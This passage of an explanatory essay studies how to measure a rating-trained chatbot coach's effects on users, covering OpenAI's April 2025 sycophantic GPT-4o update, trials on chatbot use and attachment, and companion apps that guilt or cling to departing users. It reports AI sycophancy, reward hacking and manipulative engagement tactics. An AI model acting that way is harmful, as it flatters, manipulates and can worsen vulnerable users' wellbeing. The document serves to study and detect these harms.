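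Even if the coach never misbehaves in 300 independent conversations with easily swayed twins, its true rate of misbehavior with them could be as high as about 1%. For a service with a million users, 2% of them easily swayed, that would mean up to 200 bad conversations each time all the easily swayed users talk to the coach once.

A test also loses value if the company keeps changing the coach until it passes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that models and their evaluators adapt to each other and can settle on shared blind spots, so they consider fixed benchmarks insufficient. The company could keep one set of twins for development and a second set, written by other people, only for the final decision. If the coach fails on the second set, the company should change the reward, because adding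 another filter would leave the incentive unchanged.

Simulated twins can show what the coach says to people, but not how it affects them. Whether a simulated nurse gives up on teaching depends on how the simulator models nurses, so trials with real users are needed to find out whether real nurses do the same.

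## Measuring the effects on users after release

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users. These users liked it, so the company released it to everyone. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people and encouraged their bad decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's models learn from several rewards at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

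The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics and released the update.

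The A/B test was almost bound to come out as it did, because successful training on a reward that includes thumbs up produces more of them, whether through better answers or flattery. A test that counts thumbs up therefore mostly confirms that the training worked. The testers' unease was the only evidence in the process that was independent of the reward.

After the release, the model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

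In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead, which gives a model more room to shift users' preferences slowly. OpenAI made more useful commitments in its second account. It would test for sycophancy before each release, let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B test looked good, and sometimes try models first on volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

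This is the closest real-world match to the simulated experiments with thumbs-up feedback, in a product with 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account compares versions with and without the new reward based on thumbs ratings, so that reward is a likely but unproven cause. The accounts also don't report any measurements of the effects on users' lives.

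The episode doesn't show whether the model intended to manipulate users. Training might have made pleasing phrases more common, or the model might have learned to work out what each person wanted to hear. Neither account describes a test that could distinguish between these explanations. The company released the update despite its testers' doubts, which is evidence that it trusted the wrong numbers, but not that it wanted to manipulate anyone.

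### Four weeks with a chatbot

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a much longer trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

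The differences between these groups were small. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own, but less dependent.

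These figures adjust for how long each person talked per day, but the format also affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If talking longer does harm, the adjusted figures will understate the harm from a voice that keeps people talking.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

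In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more directly. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. Theirs adjusted relationship-seeking, which includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived experience and sharing more "personal" details over time. They applied it at five strengths to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults then talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

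The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version with people who used a relationship-avoiding one. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
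| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period. So people liked these versions less over time but became more attached to them, and a company that trained on first impressions would have overestimated their appeal. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely.

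The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship is a preference shift, and the random assignment provides good evidence that the chatbot's behaviour caused it. People came to want more of something that had not made them better off. However, the researchers didn't observe whether people acted on this intention. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation, and the researchers found no such effect a month later, so a one-session test before release would have missed the shift.

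People also differed in ways the averages did not show. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting, a measure of wanting it, rose or fell. They found that 23% wanted it more while liking it less. This group was about 4 percentage points larger among people who got a relationship-seeking version than among those who got a relationship-avoiding one, or about one extra person in every 23. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one in every 11. These categories rest on noisy individual trends and are not a diagnosis of addiction.

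The researchers also randomly assigned the topic. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This resembles the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which discussing a problem helped people no more than discussing hobbies. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month had improved and those who discussed emotional matters had not. That suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the single-conversation and month-long trials.

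Neither trial varied what the model was trained on. The MIT team used instructions to create its two voices, and Kirk and colleagues used the steering vector, so both trials measured how a given behaviour affects people, not whether training on ratings produces it. Kirk and colleagues suspect that such training does produce it. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the strength that produced the most attachment in their trial. But developers changed a great deal else in those years, so the rise may have other causes.

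### People who confide in companions

Most people who use companion apps chose to, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect their wellbeing. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters. People who named companionship as their main reason for using the site had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among those who told the chatbot more about themselves. Heavy use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

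The result on self-disclosure depends on how the researchers defined companionship users. It appeared when they used the 11.8% of people who named companionship as their main purpose, but not clearly when they used the 51% who described their relationship with the chatbot as companionship.

A survey taken at one time also can't establish whether the unhappiness or the confiding came first. Someone who is unhappy and has few friends may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives did confide more. They state that their data can't establish causes. The headline of the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the data. If the coaching company saw the same pattern among its users, it would have a good reason to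 check on the people who confide most, but no evidence yet that the coach had hurt them.

### Companions that won't let people leave

Some manipulation may be a deliberate product feature. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some acted out holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used a manipulative tactic.

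The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion app for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

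| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Likelihood of quitting the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer, though not because they enjoyed it. Hinting at one more thing made people curious, and the more forceful replies got people to write back partly out of anger. Many stayed to be polite, and three quarters of the people whose later messages were read by the researchers repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt explained none of the effects, even for replies that seemed designed to cause it, but a single short chat gives people little time to become attached.

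The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, was also the one people minded least. It kept them in the conversation about six times as long as a neutral farewell without making them more likely to quit the app. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would conclude that nothing was wrong.

De Freitas and colleagues don't establish what causes the tactics. They could come from training on engagement, a line in the developer's instructions, or examples of clingy characters in the training data. Flourish didn't use them, so companions don't have to behave this way, but Flourish also makes money differently from the others, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters. The companies could find out by testing the model without the instructions, or by testing a copy saved before it was trained on engagement. The cause affects the remedy, because a company can delete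 an instruction, but a learned tactic is likely to return the next time the company trains on the same reward.

### Reported cases and lawsuits

The most serious harms on record are individual cases and allegations. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who came to believe things that weren't true. In a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur with no history of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions in May 2025. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so the update alone can't explain his case. Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits that November claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that the company hid serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman,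 claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, arguing that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI responds that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry. Even if every account is accurate, these cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. But they justify looking for rare, severe harm, which ordinary product metrics are worst at finding.

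### A holdout for the coach

To measure the coach's effects, the company should randomly assign users to three groups, two of which are holdouts that don't get the new version. The first group waits six months for any coaching, the second gets the coach as it was before training on the Sunday score, and the third gets the trained coach. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of having a coach, and comparing the last two shows the effect of training on the score, which none of the trials above measured.

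Everything else about the two coaching groups should be the same, including reminders and the way the coach says goodbye. Otherwise the company may blame the training for something its designers added, or the reverse. To learn what a particular farewell message does, the company can give it to a randomly chosen half of each group.

The main outcome should be a wellbeing measure that the company has never used for training or for choosing between versions. Someone other than the coach should collect it. The company also needs facts that don't depend on people's standards, such as hours slept or whether the nurse has applied for teacher training.

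The company has to survey everyone it assigned to a group, including people who have stopped using the coach, so that departures don't raise the average. The holdout also needs to last, because effects can reverse over time, as they did in Facebook's test of its quality scores.

Some effects show up only after people stop using the coach. The company could end coaching on a fixed date for a random half of each coaching group and survey them two weeks and three months later. If their scores dip at two weeks but recover by three months, they may just have missed the coach. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. If the nurse's wish to teach returns after coaching ends, the coach was probably suppressing it. If it doesn't return, the nurse may have really changed their mind, or the coach's influence may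 have lasted.

The company should also ask people whether they endorse the ways they have changed. It can record their goals at the start, along with which changes of mind they would welcome, and show them these answers at the end. People tend to approve of whatever they now think, so the number who changed matters as much as the share who approve. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people with the old coach give up a career goal within a year, compared with 150 of 1,000 with the new one, and 80% of those people in each group are glad they did. The approval rates are identical, but the new coach has led 90 more people to give up a goal, and the number who aren't glad has risen from 12 to 30.

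### What the average hides

Suppose the trained coach raises wellbeing by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale for 98% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 2%, the share of easily influenced users that was enough for a chatbot to learn to target them in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The average change is

0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.49 − 0.20 = +0.29

The company would report an improvement. With a million users, 20,000 people would be much worse off.

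A treated group of 1,000 would contain only about 20 users harmed by the coach. If half of them stopped answering surveys because of that harm, the measured average would rise to 0.39, making the coach look better.

Counting how many people got much worse would not reliably reveal the harm, because wellbeing scores go up and down for many reasons. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points without any effect from the coach, about 25.2% of the holdout group would drop by 10 points or more, compared with 24.7% of the treated group. The treated group's share is slightly lower because, even in this count, the small gain for many users outweighs the large loss for a few.

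The company therefore has to look at the right people separately. The table shows how many people it would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the trained coach and the holdout at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Whom the company compares | True difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | +0.29 | About 42,000 |
| The tenth of users it considers most at risk, if this includes everyone harmed | −1.6 | About 1,400 |
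| Only the users who would be harmed, if it could pick them out in advance | −10 | About 36 |

Even a rough guess about who is at risk greatly reduces the number of participants needed. A trial of 1,000 people per group would include only about 100 from the tenth most at risk, not the 1,400 needed, so the company should recruit extra people from that tenth. Surveying each person several times would also help, because some of the random variation would cancel out.

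The studies above suggest whom to include. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who had used companion apps before, and Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among companionship users who disclosed a lot. Such correlations are good enough for choosing whom to watch, but the company must group people by what it knew before coaching began. How much the nurse confides in the coach in March depends partly on the coach, so grouping people by how much they confide during coaching would repeat the problem with adjusting for minutes of use.

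The company also shouldn't test every subgroup it can think of. If it tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% significance level and none has been harmed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. The company could name three or four subgroups in advance and treat differences in any others as leads to check in a new sample.

Finally, the company has to decide before the trial what would make it withdraw the coach, for example a loss of more than three points in any of the named subgroups. Without such a rule, it will have to weigh a few worrying results from a small group against a rising average, much as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts. Someone outside the product team should watch the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial early, since people in the treated group may be getting worse while the company waits for enough data.
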